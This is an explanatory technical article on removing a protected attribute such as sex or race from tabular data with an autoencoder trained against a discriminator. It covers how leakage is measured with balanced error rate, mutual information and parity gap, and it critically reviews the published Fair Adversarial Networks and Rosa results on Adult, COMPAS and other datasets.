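# Removing a protected attribute from tabular data with an autoencoder trained against a discriminator

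## Why deleting the column is not enough, and how leakage is measured

Adversarial attribute removal rewrites a table of personal records so that nobody can work out one chosen characteristic of the people in it. This protected attribute (S in formulas) is usually one that the law bars from decisions, such as race, sex or age. One neural network, the autoencoder, rewrites each record with as little change as possible, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to predict the protected attribute from the result. Whenever the discriminator succeeds, training adjusts the autoencoder to change the records further. The output is an altered table with the same columns as the original, apart from the protected one.

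Altering the table is practical because a lender or an employer can then give it to any analyst, who can train a model on it with standard software, even for a purpose nobody foresaw. Such a model is called a downstream model. *Fair Adversarial Networks* (Čevora, 2020) contrasts this approach with methods that build fairness into each model separately. Those methods require the analyst to choose one of several incompatible definitions of fairness and then write a special loss function, the formula that training minimises.

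### Proxies

Deleting the protected column is far easier, but it fails because someone can guess the missing values from proxies, which are other columns or combinations of columns. Suppose a bank trains a model on twenty years of loans. The model learns a link between one postcode and default, and the bank turns down applicants who live there. If most residents of that postcode belong to one racial group, the bank has harmed that group even though its data contain no record of anyone's skin colour. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses this case to explain what Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call redundant encodings, where other data happen to record group membership as well.

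Occupation can reveal sex, just as postcode can reveal race, because some professions employ almost only men or almost only women. Deleting these columns too would discard useful information, as Čevora points out that address and previous profession are among the most useful facts in many datasets. Sometimes the protected attribute can also be inferred from many weak clues combined. *Classification*, a chapter of the 2023 textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of browsing history. Visits to pinterest.com were slightly more common among American women than among men. This difference is far too small to classify anybody, but hundreds of such differences together identify a person's sex with high accuracy.

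Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict re-arrest within two years from sex, age and four counts of earlier offences. They left race out, but all six columns were associated with it, and the predicted risks still differed drastically between racial groups.

### Repairing one column at a time

If deleting columns is too crude, one can keep each column and adjust its values until it has the same distribution in every group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) does this by rank. In its invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair gives both groups a distribution halfway between, with mean 475 and standard deviation 75. A woman two standard deviations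 above the female average drops from 750 to 625, and a man equally far above the male average rises from 500 to 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the score no longer contains any information about sex.

Two columns can together reveal a protected attribute that neither reveals alone. For example, a firm might have two sites of equal size, where half the staff at each site are women and half work part-time. In the north all the part-timers are women, and in the south all the full-timers are. Site and working hours each have the same distribution among men as among women, so neither column alone reveals anything about sex, but together they reveal the sex of every employee. A repair that adjusts each column separately would therefore leave both unchanged.

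Johndrow and Lum produced a milder version of this in a simulation with two columns whose relationship differed between the groups. Repairing each column separately narrowed the difference between the groups' predictions, but one group kept a much longer tail of high values. The difference almost disappeared when they took the first column into account in adjusting the second. Their general method adjusts the columns in order, keeping only the part of each that the protected attribute and the already adjusted columns cannot predict. It also worked on the Florida records, with little loss of accuracy. However, it requires someone to choose and check a separate statistical model for every column, and the protection depends on how well those models fit.

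### The autoencoder and the discriminator

Adversarial training uses a neural network to do that search for revealing combinations. In an autoencoder, the encoder compresses a record into a hidden code, a list of numbers that represents the record but can't be read as columns, and the decoder rebuilds the record from the code. Ordinarily, an autoencoder is trained only to make the rebuilt record match the original. The mismatch is called the distortion and is usually measured by the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt values, averaged over all records and columns.

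Attribute removal adds the discriminator, which receives the rebuilt records and, during training, the true value of S for each. The two networks train alternately. The autoencoder updates its settings to lower a weighted sum of the distortion and the discriminator's success (systems differ in how they write this second term), and then the discriminator trains on the newly altered records. Because the discriminator receives whole records, it can learn the rule that links site, hours and sex in the imaginary firm. The autoencoder then has to break that rule, for instance by scrambling the hours.

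If the discriminator fails to predict the protected attribute, that is weak evidence on its own that the attribute is gone, since a better discriminator might have succeeded. Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warned in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that later users may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it. Testers therefore train new classifiers on the finished table, called "attackers" to distinguish them from the discriminator used in training.

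The two terms in the sum conflict, and minimizing either one alone gives a useless result. An autoencoder that copies its input exactly has zero distortion but leaks everything the original columns leaked. If it instead turns every record into the same average row, nothing leaks, but the table is worthless. Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019) encountered this second failure in *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, where early versions of their system, GANSan, produced the same profile for every input.

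A constant table is also a baseline for measuring distortion. If every column has a variance of 1, replacing all values with their column averages produces a mean squared error of exactly 1. An altered table with an error near 1 is therefore about as far from the original, by this measure, as a table with no information in it.

### Why accuracy misleads

Leakage is how well someone can still predict the protected attribute from the output. The natural way to measure it is to compare an attacker's accuracy with the majority rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. If 90% of people have that value, an attacker who has learned nothing can still score 90%.

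The altered table can still leak the protected attribute even when an attacker's accuracy is no higher than the majority rate. For example, suppose 10% of people belong to a minority, and the altered table sorts everyone into two cells.

| | Share of all records | Minority share within the cell | Minority records (% of all) | Majority records (% of all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 20% | 40% | 8 | 12 |
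| Cell B | 80% | 2.5% | 2 | 78 |

Majority members outnumber minority members in both cells, so no attacker can do better than guessing "majority" for everyone, which is right 90% of the time. But someone in cell A is sixteen times as likely to belong to the minority as someone in cell B, and a lender who rejected everybody in cell A would reject four fifths of the minority.

The balanced error rate, or BER, exposes this. It is the plain average of the attacker's error rates on the two groups, whatever their sizes:

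BER = ½ × [P(guess is 1 when S = 0) + P(guess is 0 when S = 1)]

Always guessing "majority" is wrong for every minority record and no majority record, so its BER is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as chance. The rule "minority if in cell A" misses 2 of the 10 minority records (0.2) and mislabels 12 of the 90 majority records (0.133), so its BER is 0.167. Its accuracy is 86%, four points below the 90% from always guessing "majority", so a tester who looked only at accuracy would discard the attack that reveals the most.

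Feldman and colleagues call a protected attribute predictable from a table if any rule can predict it with a low balanced error rate (BER). A tester can try only some rules, so a measured BER of 0.45 shows that the table leaks at least that much, but a better rule might reach 0.3.

### From leakage to unequal decisions

What usually matters in the end is how a downstream model treats people. The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable predictions:

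parity gap = |P(favourable when S = 0) − P(favourable when S = 1)|

The parity gap describes a particular model's output, whereas BER describes what an attacker can extract from the table. BER matters mainly because it limits the parity gap, since any yes-or-no decision can be read as a guess about group membership. For example, a model might accept 40% of women and 50% of men. If "accept" is read as "man" and "reject" as "woman", the guess is wrong for the 40% of women who are accepted and the 50% of men who are rejected, a BER of 0.45. The parity gap is 0.10, which equals 1 − 2 × 0.45, and the same formula holds for every such decision. So if no attacker can push the BER below 0.45, no model that relies on the altered table alone can have a parity gap above 0.10, even if its maker intends it to.

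Feldman and colleagues used this relation to connect BER with the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a selection process looks suspect when one group's success rate is no more than four fifths of the other's. Acceptance rates of 40% and 50% are exactly at this threshold. The BER needed to rule out a violation is 0.5 minus one eighth of the disadvantaged group's selection rate, so a process that accepts few people requires a BER very close to 0.5.

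Mutual information measures leakage without reference to any single rule. It starts from entropy, H, a measure of how uncertain a quantity is, and asks how much of the uncertainty about S disappears once someone has seen the table T:

I(S; T) = H(S) + H(T) − H(S, T)

The mutual information is zero only if S and T are statistically independent. In the two-cell example, using natural logarithms, the initial uncertainty about minority status is 0.325, and knowing the cell reduces it to 0.228. The mutual information is therefore 0.097, about 30% of the initial uncertainty. Unlike two-group BER, this measure also applies to attributes with many values, such as age. However, with a dozen interacting columns, nobody can compute it by counting, and estimates depend on another model.

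### The Adult census data

Much of the evidence on attribute removal comes from one dataset, the Adult census data. Each record lists a person's age, education, occupation, marital status and similar details, and the usual task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex is the usual protected attribute. The full dataset has 48,842 records; Aïvodji and colleagues removed those with missing values and kept 45,222. In the remaining records, 24.78% of people earn more than $50,000, with a rate of 31.24% among men and 11.35% among women.

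Those three percentages imply that about 32.5% of the people in the dataset are women. The GANSan paper gives 36.21%, which cannot be right because it would make the overall rate 24.0%. Other counts agree with the lower figure. For example, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports 68% men. The majority rate for sex is therefore about 67.5%, and an attacker's accuracy on Adult means little unless compared with that rate.

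Income is itself a proxy for sex here. Guessing "man" for everyone above 50,000 dollars and "woman" for everyone else gives a BER of 0.40, even though men are the majority in both groups and "man" is always the most accurate guess. An altered table that reveals income perfectly therefore cannot have a BER above 0.40, so hiding sex completely requires losing some information about income.

The original columns leak far more than that. Ceccon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the other columns. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, its scores correctly identified which was which 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The attackers that Aïvodji and colleagues trained on the unaltered data reached a balanced error rate (BER) of 0.15 or less. Much of the leakage comes from the "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

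All these averages miss leaks that affect few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, counted 242 people in the full table who work in private household service, 94.2% of them women. The mutual information between holding that job and sex is 0.004, compared with about 0.64 for complete disclosure. The rule "woman if in household service" has a BER of 0.493, practically chance, because it doesn't help classify the other 48,600 people. For the 242, though, the job almost completely discloses their sex. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes judging a column by its most revealing value and flagging it when that value multiplies the odds of group membership by a set factor, 19 in the Adult test. This catches the household workers, but the test examines one column at a time, as Sharma acknowledges, so the firm with two sites would pass it.

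## Fair Adversarial Networks: the autoencoder, the discriminator and their losses

Čevora developed Fair Adversarial Networks at illumr, a London company. In December 2019 illumr released Rosa, a web-based tool built on the same principles. *Demonstrating Rosa* (Wilkinson and Čevora, 2020) applied the tool to the five datasets Čevora had used to test the method.

Čevora criticised earlier methods of repairing data on three grounds. Most of these methods assumed a linear relationship between the protected attribute and the other columns. They overlooked columns that reveal the attribute only in combination, like site and working hours in the imaginary firm. None could handle a continuous attribute such as age, and they had difficulty even with attributes with several categories. A neural network used as the discriminator can in principle learn both nonlinear relationships and combinations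 of columns.

### What each network minimises

The autoencoder turns a record x into a rebuilt record y, using adjustable numbers called weights. The discriminator, which Čevora calls the "Racist Network", turns y into a guess at the protected attribute. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to lower this loss:

autoencoder loss = MSE(y, x) + c × D̂ + R

The first term is the distortion, measured as mean squared error. D̂ is an estimate of how well a discriminator could predict the protected attribute from the altered records, and the constant c sets how much distortion is worth accepting to reduce D̂. R stands for regularisers, extra penalties that discourage unwanted solutions. A regulariser might penalise a rebuilt record in which someone is 60% married and 40% single. Čevora writes only that the regularisers ensure the quality of the final encoding.

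A small example shows what c does. Suppose a table has 20 columns, each with a variance of 1. One column matches the person's sex exactly, with −1 for women and +1 for men, and half the people are women. The other 19 columns contain no information about sex. Replacing every value in the sex column with 0 adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the distortion and cuts the discriminator's accuracy from 100% to 50%. If D̂ is accuracy written as a fraction, this gives a lower loss than leaving the column alone only when 0.5 × c is more than 0.05, so c has to be above 0.1.

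In a table with 100 columns the same threshold would be 0.02, so a value of c that suits one table can be wrong for another. Čevora gives no values for c, and concedes that the network design and hyper-parameters (settings, such as c, chosen before training) were not optimal.

The loss contains no term for what the analyst eventually wants to predict, so the resulting table can be used for any purpose. But this also means that flattening the column that best predicts loan defaults raises the loss by the same amount as flattening one that nobody will ever use.

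Fair Adversarial Networks are easily confused with a similar method that trains a predictor. Among fairness methods, pre-processing alters the data before anyone trains a model, and in-processing changes the training of the model itself. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue lists Fair Adversarial Networks as in-processing, and describes a predictor network that learns the main task while a discriminator is trained to recover the protected attribute from the predictor's hidden representations. But the method in the paper it cites, by Čevora, has no predictor and alters the data beforehand. A system built from the catalogue's description would require knowing the task in advance, and would produce one model instead of a reusable table.

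The discriminator has a loss of its own, the cross-entropy. It depends on the probability that the discriminator assigned to each person's true group:

discriminator loss = −average of ln(probability assigned to the true group)

A discriminator that predicts everyone's sex correctly and with certainty has a loss of 0. One that always outputs "50% man, 50% woman" has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, and one that is confidently wrong has a much higher loss. The formula also works for three age bands, but Čevora notes that the discriminator would need a different loss for age in years.

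The autoencoder's loss includes D̂, which Čevora defines as the discriminator's true performance, "such as the cross-entropy function". Because the autoencoder minimises D̂, it has to be a measure that rises as the discriminator improves, such as accuracy or negative cross-entropy. Ordinary cross-entropy falls as predictions improve, so both networks would be lowering the same quantity, and the autoencoder would rewrite the records to make sex or race as easy to predict as possible. Čevora's plots are consistent with a measure that rises, since they show the fully trained discriminator's performance as a proportion of correct predictions.

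### One round of training

The training schedule resembles that of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce artificial data, such as pictures, and another learns to distinguish them from real data. In Čevora's version each round has three steps:

1. Update the autoencoder's weights once, to lower the autoencoder loss.
2. Pass the records through the updated autoencoder to produce a new altered table.
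3. Update the discriminator's weights k times, to lower its cross-entropy on that table.

The rounds continue until they meet a stopping criterion, and the output is the altered table. Čevora specifies neither k nor the criterion, and writes that it is unclear when to stop training.

In the first step, the discriminator's weights stay fixed. Its output depends on the values in the altered record, so one can calculate how a slight change in each value would affect its success. Backpropagating this result through the autoencoder gives the direction in which to move each of the autoencoder's weights. If the discriminator relies on a combination of site and working hours, the autoencoder therefore learns to change that combination.

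Only the two losses use the true values of the protected attribute. In Čevora's formula, the autoencoder's only input is the record x, so a bank could use a trained autoencoder to rewrite a new applicant's record without knowing the applicant's race. The rank-based repair of Feldman and colleagues can't be used this way, because adjusting a person's score requires knowing their group.

### A discriminator that has not caught up

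When the discriminator fails, the information may be gone, or the autoencoder may have encoded it in a way the discriminator can't yet use. For example, suppose the discriminator for the 20-column table has learned to predict "man" whenever the revealing column is above 0. The autoencoder can defeat it by raising every woman's value from −1 to 0.1, so that the discriminator predicts "man" for everybody. The discriminator then trains on the new table and moves its dividing line to 0.55, halfway between the women's 0.1 and the men's 1. The autoencoder can then return the women's values to −1 and lower the men's to 0.5, so that the discriminator predicts "woman" for everybody.

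| Revealing column | Women's value | Men's value | Distortion within the column | Accuracy of the current discriminator | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Women raised past 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.605 | 50% | 100% |
| Men lowered past 0.55 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 50% | 100% |
| Flattened | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Both tricks distort the data less than flattening the column does, but neither hides the protected attribute once the discriminator has adapted. Real updates are smaller than these jumps, and a larger k lets the discriminator adapt more in each round. Still, as long as the loss depends on the current discriminator, either trick gives the autoencoder a lower loss than actually removing the attribute.

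Čevora therefore distinguishes the current discriminator's performance from D̄, the performance it would reach after full training on the current table. Only D̄ shows how much the table leaks. Using D̄ also means the autoencoder gains nothing by swapping the sexes around. If a swap made the current discriminator confidently wrong about everyone, its cross-entropy would be very high, but the table would still reveal everyone's sex, because reversing each answer would make it correct. A fully trained discriminator would already have reversed its answers.

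For an ideal discriminator, with unlimited data and the ability to learn any rule, full-training performance corresponds exactly to mutual information. The lowest cross-entropy that it can reach on a table T is

H(S) − I(S; T)

or the initial uncertainty about the protected attribute less whatever the table reveals. If even the ideal discriminator can't get below H(S), nothing leaks.

Measuring D̄ in every round would take far too long. In Čevora's tests, full training meant three runs of 10,000 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the data. If the autoencoder needed 1,000 updates, full training after each one would take 30 million epochs. Čevora points out that measuring D̄ would also require a guarantee that the discriminator's hyper-parameters were the best possible.

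The loss therefore contains D̂ instead, which approximates how well the discriminator would perform after full training. Computing it takes a single forward pass, in which the altered records are run through the current discriminator once, without training it further. Čevora reports that the estimate is noisy but gives good gradients, so it indicates well enough which way to move the autoencoder's weights. The current discriminator's ordinary cross-entropy is "fundamentally unsuitable" for this purpose.

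How the estimate works is a trade secret, but a single pass does contain more information than the accuracy. In the third row of the table above, the discriminator classifies everybody as a woman, but it would normally assign the men a higher probability of being male than the women. A measure that compared the two groups' probabilities, regardless of which side of 50% they fell on, would detect the leak, but it would miss information that the autoencoder had moved into a column the discriminator currently gives no weight. It is not known whether D̂ resembles such a measure.

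Čevora also withholds the regularisers and a mechanism for stabilising the training, treating all of this as illumr's intellectual property. Standard techniques and heavy tuning are supposedly enough to repeat the success on one dataset at a time, and published methods can compute the discriminator's best response directly. But nobody outside the company can reproduce these results exactly. That matters more than usual because Čevora credits the success on five different datasets to the secret estimate, yet reports no comparison with the same system trained without it.

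### Keeping the state with the lowest loss

Adversarial training is known to be unstable. The two networks may improve for a while and then start to oscillate, or one may get too far ahead of the other. Čevora guards against this with a ratchet, which always keeps the network state with the lowest autoencoder loss so far. If training fails in round 800, for example, the state saved in round 600 is still available. Čevora admits that the convergence may look "fairly sub-optimal" but considers it good enough, partly because of the ratchet.

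The loss includes D̂, which is a noisy estimate, so the lowest of many recorded losses is usually one that the noise happened to lower. Suppose 1,000 rounds all have the same true loss, and the estimate adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest recorded loss will on average be about 0.065 below the true one. In the 20-column table, flattening the revealing column adds only 0.05 to the reconstruction loss, so an error of this size could outweigh the difference between a state that hides sex and one that doesn't.

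Systematic errors are worse. If D̂ were the current discriminator's accuracy, the ratchet would keep the third row of the table, where the men's value is 0.5, over the flattened column, because the discriminator is 50% accurate on both and the third row has an eighth of the distortion. Čevora designed the estimate to avoid this mistake, but the ratchet is most likely to select any such mistakes that remain. Ordinary training can correct an error in a later round, whereas the ratchet keeps it unless a later state has a still lower loss.

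A safer procedure would save several states with low losses, train new attackers on each, and choose the state that leaks least. It would then attack that state once more, using records not used to choose it. Čevora trained new attackers to measure leakage, but the ratchet selects states by their loss.

### The test on five datasets

Čevora tested the method by training attackers on the altered tables. Each attacker was a network with one hidden layer, as wide as the dataset. Čevora trained it for 10,000 epochs from each of three random starting points and took the best result on held-out validation records as the full-training performance. Čevora reports that on all five datasets the attacker's accuracy fell to the benchmark, the majority rate, while the distortion settled towards a minimum.

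The published captions give the protected attribute but not the number of records. Most of these numbers are available elsewhere, and Wilkinson and Čevora describe how they coded the attributes for the tests of Rosa.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attribute | Coding in the Rosa tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism at a Brazilian courier company | 740 absences, 36 employees | Age | Under 35, 35 to 45, over 45 |
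| New York schools | Not stated | Majority Black/Hispanic | Yes or no |
| Heart disease | 303 patients in Cleveland | Sex | Two values |
| COMPAS criminal records | 11,757 people, before removing some racial groups | Race | African-American or Caucasian |
| US communities and crime | 1,994 communities | "Majority Black" | Top quarter by share of Black residents, or not |

The attacker's accuracy is hard to interpret without the distortion, because a constant table would also reduce every attacker to the majority rate. Čevora plots the distortion in arbitrary units, so a reader can see that it falls but not whether it ends near 0.1 or near 1, the value for a table with no information in it. Tests of Rosa provide indirect evidence that some useful information survives, since models trained on its output could still make predictions.

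The autoencoder probably had to distort the schools data considerably. NYC Data Science Academy's *Data Study on NYCDOE Public Schools' Demographics* (2018) found a correlation of −0.75 between a school's share of Black and Hispanic pupils and its average English score. The English score alone accounts for 56% of the variation in that share (0.75 squared), and the dataset has over a hundred columns. If the altered table kept the English scores intact, it would still show fairly well which schools have a Black or Hispanic majority.

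Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of leakage, as the 90/10 example showed, and it becomes less sensitive as the majority rate rises. At a majority rate of 75%, a set of records can have almost three times the usual odds of belonging to the minority without affecting the best attacker's accuracy. At 95%, the odds can be almost nineteen times as high.

This makes the coding of the communities data important. If the label marks the top quarter of communities, as in the Rosa tests, the majority rate is about 75%. If it marks communities where most residents are Black, as Čevora's caption states, the rate is probably much higher. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) gives the share of Black residents on a scale from 0 to 1, rescaled to fit the data. The mean is 0.18 and the median is 0.06, so most communities are near the bottom of the scale. The file also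 has columns for the share of white residents and the share of Black police officers. Wilkinson and Čevora removed columns about a community's racial profile before testing Rosa, but Čevora's paper doesn't mention whether they were in the table for the earlier test. If they were, the protected attribute was much harder for the autoencoder to remove.

Reporting the attackers' cross-entropy would have taken no extra work, because the discriminator already minimises this loss. In the 90/10 example, a fully trained attacker and one that uses only the group sizes have the same accuracy, but their cross-entropies are 0.228 and 0.325 respectively.

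The attacker also had the same design as the discriminator used in training, so the test shows only that a fresh copy of the discriminator fails. A deeper network or a set of decision trees might pick up a pattern that this design misses. Čevora did not run any earlier repair method on the same data. Nobody knows how much of the leakage in real datasets comes from curved relationships or combinations of columns, so without that comparison the results can't show that the new method removes what simpler ones leave behind. Continuous attributes are also untested. Čevora scores the age attackers by their proportion of correct predictions, which implies that they predicted age bands rather than years.

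Small samples add uncertainty. The caption for the heart data credits hospitals in Hungary, Switzerland, Long Beach and Cleveland, which contributed 920 patients between them according to the documentation file, *heart disease.names*. But the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) lists only 303 instances and notes that machine-learning researchers had used only the Cleveland records. Wilkinson and Čevora also used the Cleveland records. If a fifth of the 303 patients were used for validation, the attacker's accuracy would be measured on about 60 people. At around 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 12 percentage points either way, so an attacker with a real advantage of several points could easily score no better than the majority rate.

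The COMPAS data allow a much more precise test, because with 2,000 validation records and an accuracy near 60%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The data are named after a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, they cover everyone screened with the tool in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014.

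Čevora calls any remaining discrimination "statistically insignificant" but likely still present, and suggests that insignificance could be the criterion for success. The paper reports no significance test. The criterion would also be poor for small datasets, because a real leak is less likely to be statistically significant when there are fewer records.

### Thirty-six couriers

Each row of the absenteeism data is one absence, as *2.2 The Dataset*, a guide to the file, explains, so one employee may appear in many rows. Both papers instead describe the file as containing employees' total absence over three years, as if each row were a person. The header in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Absenteeism at work* (2018) lists 36 different employee numbers, so the 740 rows average about 20 per person.

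Many columns describe the employee rather than the absence, including height, weight, number of children and distance from home to work. Together they identify a person almost as well as a name. If Čevora divided the rows at random between training and validation, nearly every employee would be in both parts. An attacker could then learn that the tall courier who lives 50 kilometres away is over 45, and recognise the same courier in the validation rows without learning anything about age in general.

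This makes the attack easier, so its failure is in one way more impressive. But the autoencoder trained on the same 36 people, so it may have learned to disguise those people in particular, and a newly hired courier's age could still be recognisable in the altered table. Testing this would require keeping all the rows of some employees out of training, but a fifth of the workforce is only seven people, too few to measure accuracy across three age bands. If Čevora did add up each person's absences first, as the description of the file suggests, the whole dataset had only 36 records.

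### Equal treatment as the only option

Čevora also says that minimising distortion and leakage together is always a compromise, and that illumr was exploring reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to adjust the hyper-parameters while the networks train.

Even when removal works, it has a limitation, because whoever alters the table chooses a definition of fairness for everyone who uses it. If no attacker can beat a balanced error rate of 0.5, every model that uses only the altered table must have a parity gap of zero, meaning that both groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. This is one of several competing definitions of fairness, and an analyst who would have preferred another, such as equal error rates for both groups, may no longer be able to satisfy it. Čevora nevertheless presents the absence of detectable bias in the data as a universal definition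 that spares analysts from having to choose one.

Čevora acknowledges that the method removes all discrimination, including positive discrimination, even where favouring a disadvantaged group might break a cycle of deprivation. The New York schools data, for example, come from PASSNYC, a non-profit that looks for talented pupils in under-performing schools so that a more diverse group will sit the entrance test for the city's elite high schools. If PASSNYC wanted to offer extra help to schools with a Black or Hispanic majority, it could not use a successfully altered table to find them.

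## What the altered data does to predictions: the Rosa tests on five datasets

To test Rosa on each of the five datasets, Wilkinson and Čevora fitted one model to the original table without the protected column and another of the same kind to Rosa's output, then compared the average predictions for two groups. They used basic models from a free software library to imitate an inexperienced analyst. Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, predicted reoffending, long absences and heart disease. Linear regression predicted two numerical outcomes, a school's economic need and a community's rate of violent crime.

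For the yes-or-no outcomes, the first figure in each pair below is the gap among people without the outcome, and the second is the gap among people with it. R² is the share of the variation in a numerical outcome that the predictions account for.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Gap, original table | Gap, after Rosa | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | African-American and white | 0.10 and 0.13 | 0.00 and 0.01 | Accuracy 67% to 63% |
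| Long absence from work | Over 45 and under 35 | 0.08 and 0.19 | 0.02 and 0.01 | Accuracy 72% to 65% |
| Heart disease | Men and women | 0.07 and 0.03 | 0.00 and 0.00 | Accuracy 74% to 67% |
| School's economic need | Majority Black or Hispanic, and other | 0.31 | 0.12 | R² 0.57 to 0.35 |
| Violent crime | Top quarter by share of Black residents, and other | 0.36 | 0.19 | R² 0.69 to 0.52 |

### What vanished along with the racial gap

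On the original criminal records, African-Americans who did not reoffend had an average estimated risk of 0.37, higher than the 0.33 for white defendants who reoffended. On the data altered by Rosa, the averages for all four combinations of race and reoffending were between 0.35 and 0.37.

The difference in estimates between reoffenders and non-reoffenders also shrank, from 0.09 to 0.02 among African-Americans and from 0.06 to 0.01 among white defendants. This is partly because the estimates became less spread out overall, but even relative to the spread, the difference among African-Americans fell by about half. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen African-American reoffender had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 68% of the time before Rosa and 59% afterwards (chance would give 50%).

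An accuracy of 63% is probably no better than a constant guess. The average estimate from a logistic regression normally equals the share of people who have the outcome. Averages of about 0.36 therefore imply that about 36% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right about 64% of the time. The model trained on Rosa's output came close to making that prediction for everyone, because its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.06 and very few of them can have exceeded 0.5.

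### Equal averages, unequal decisions

Among employees with long absences, the average estimate after Rosa was 0.40 for those under 35 and 0.41 for those over 45, but the standard deviation was 0.17 for the younger group and 0.11 for the older one. Suppose an employer rejects every applicant with an estimate above 0.6. If the estimates are normally distributed, that rule would reject about 12% of the younger group and 4% of the older one, even though their averages are almost equal.

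The absenteeism model may also have been of little use even before Rosa. Wilkinson and Čevora defined a long absence as one in the top quarter. If exactly a quarter of the records had that label, always predicting "no" would be right 75% of the time, more often than either model. The average estimates suggest a share nearer 37%, perhaps because many absences were tied at the cut-off length. In that case, always predicting "no" would be right about 63% of the time, just below the model's 65% after Rosa.

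The heart disease model remained more useful. Roughly half the patients were ill, so 67% is well above a constant guess. But Wilkinson and Čevora chose this dataset because doctors too often miss heart disease in women, and using Rosa's table would leave more of these women undiagnosed. Before Rosa, the average estimate was 0.64 for women with the disease and 0.67 for men with the disease. Afterwards both averages were 0.54. If the estimates were normally distributed and a clinic investigated everyone with an estimate above 0.5, it would miss about 22% of the ill women and 14% of the ill men using the original table, and about 37% and 36% using Rosa's.

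### Schools and crime

In the fourth test, the true average need is 0.76 for schools where most pupils are Black or Hispanic and 0.42 for other schools, a gap of 0.34. The model trained on the original table predicted a gap of 0.31, and the model trained on Rosa's table predicted 0.12. Wilkinson and Čevora nevertheless conclude that Rosa brought the difference "far closer to the true value".

The paper's conclusion holds only when the gap is divided by the average spread within the groups. That ratio is 1.93 for the true values, 4.43 for the original model and 1.26 after Rosa. The original model's ratio was high because its predictions had a spread of only 0.07 within each group, compared with 0.16 for the true index. Predictions normally vary less than the outcome, since no model captures everything that makes one school differ from another, so a model that estimates the gap correctly will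 usually have a higher ratio than the true values.

Wilkinson and Čevora also write that the original model overestimated need in the schools they call majority Black, but their table shows a slight underestimate, 0.75 against a true value of 0.76. After Rosa altered the data, the estimate for these schools fell to 0.69, while the estimate for the other schools rose to 0.57, which is 0.15 too high. If PASSNYC, the charity that compiled the data, had relied on the new estimates, it would have directed less help to Black and Hispanic pupils.

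The remaining gap also means that Rosa's table still leaked information about group membership, because the predictions can be used to guess the group. If the predictions are normally distributed, the rule "majority Black or Hispanic if predicted need is above 0.62" would have a BER of about 0.26, and a similar rule for crime would have a BER of about 0.33. Čevora had reported that attackers did no better than the majority rate on both datasets, so either the settings differed or those attackers missed information that a linear regression picked up without being trained to predict group membership.

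Wilkinson and Čevora argue that the predicted crime gap should be smaller than the recorded one, because police records exaggerate the difference between Black and white communities. The recorded gap is 0.33, and Rosa reduced the predicted gap from 0.36 to 0.19. But the published loss doesn't account for how much of the recorded gap is due to biased policing, so 0.19 reflects the balance between distortion and leakage and is not an estimate of the true difference.

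All these figures come from one randomly selected run per dataset. Wilkinson and Čevora write that repeated runs varied only marginally, but give no numbers. Repeated runs on the same records also don't show how much the results would change with records from other people. In a file of 303 heart patients, a drop of seven percentage points is about 21 patients.

### Biased labels

Wilkinson and Čevora reply that nobody can measure the accuracy of a fair model against biased records. "Reoffending" in the Florida data means a new arrest, and they cite evidence that Black Americans are arrested for marijuana possession 3.7 times as often as white Americans, though the two groups report similar use.

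Correcting for police bias can make a model better at predicting reoffending but lower its measured accuracy, because accuracy is measured against arrests. Suppose 40 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, and the police catch 30 of them in the first group and 15 in the second. A perfect forecast of reoffending would count as wrong for the 10 reoffenders in the first group and the 25 in the second who were never caught, so its measured accuracy would be 82.5%. A model that predicted arrests perfectly, including the effect of police bias, would score 100%.

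But one could give the same reply to any loss of accuracy, even if the table had no information left in it. A better test would start from clean data, add a known bias, and measure accuracy against the clean version. Wilkinson and Čevora report that accuracy rose in tests of this kind on synthetic data, but they publish no figures. They acknowledge that the result depends on assumptions about how human bias works.

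The published tables allow a partial check. If bias has raised or lowered the labels of a whole group, that can justify a change in the group's average prediction, but not a worse ability to tell its members apart. For numerical predictions, one can separate the two effects because a group's mean squared error is the sum of the square of its average error and the variance of the individual errors around that average.

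In the crime data, predictions after Rosa are 0.10 too low on average for the quarter of communities with the largest share of Black residents, and 0.04 too high for the rest. These two errors account for only about 0.06 of the 0.17 fall in R². The other 0.11 comes from poorer predictions within each group. Biased policing could explain some of that 0.11 only if its effect varies within a group, for example if the police patrol some Black neighbourhoods much more heavily than others.

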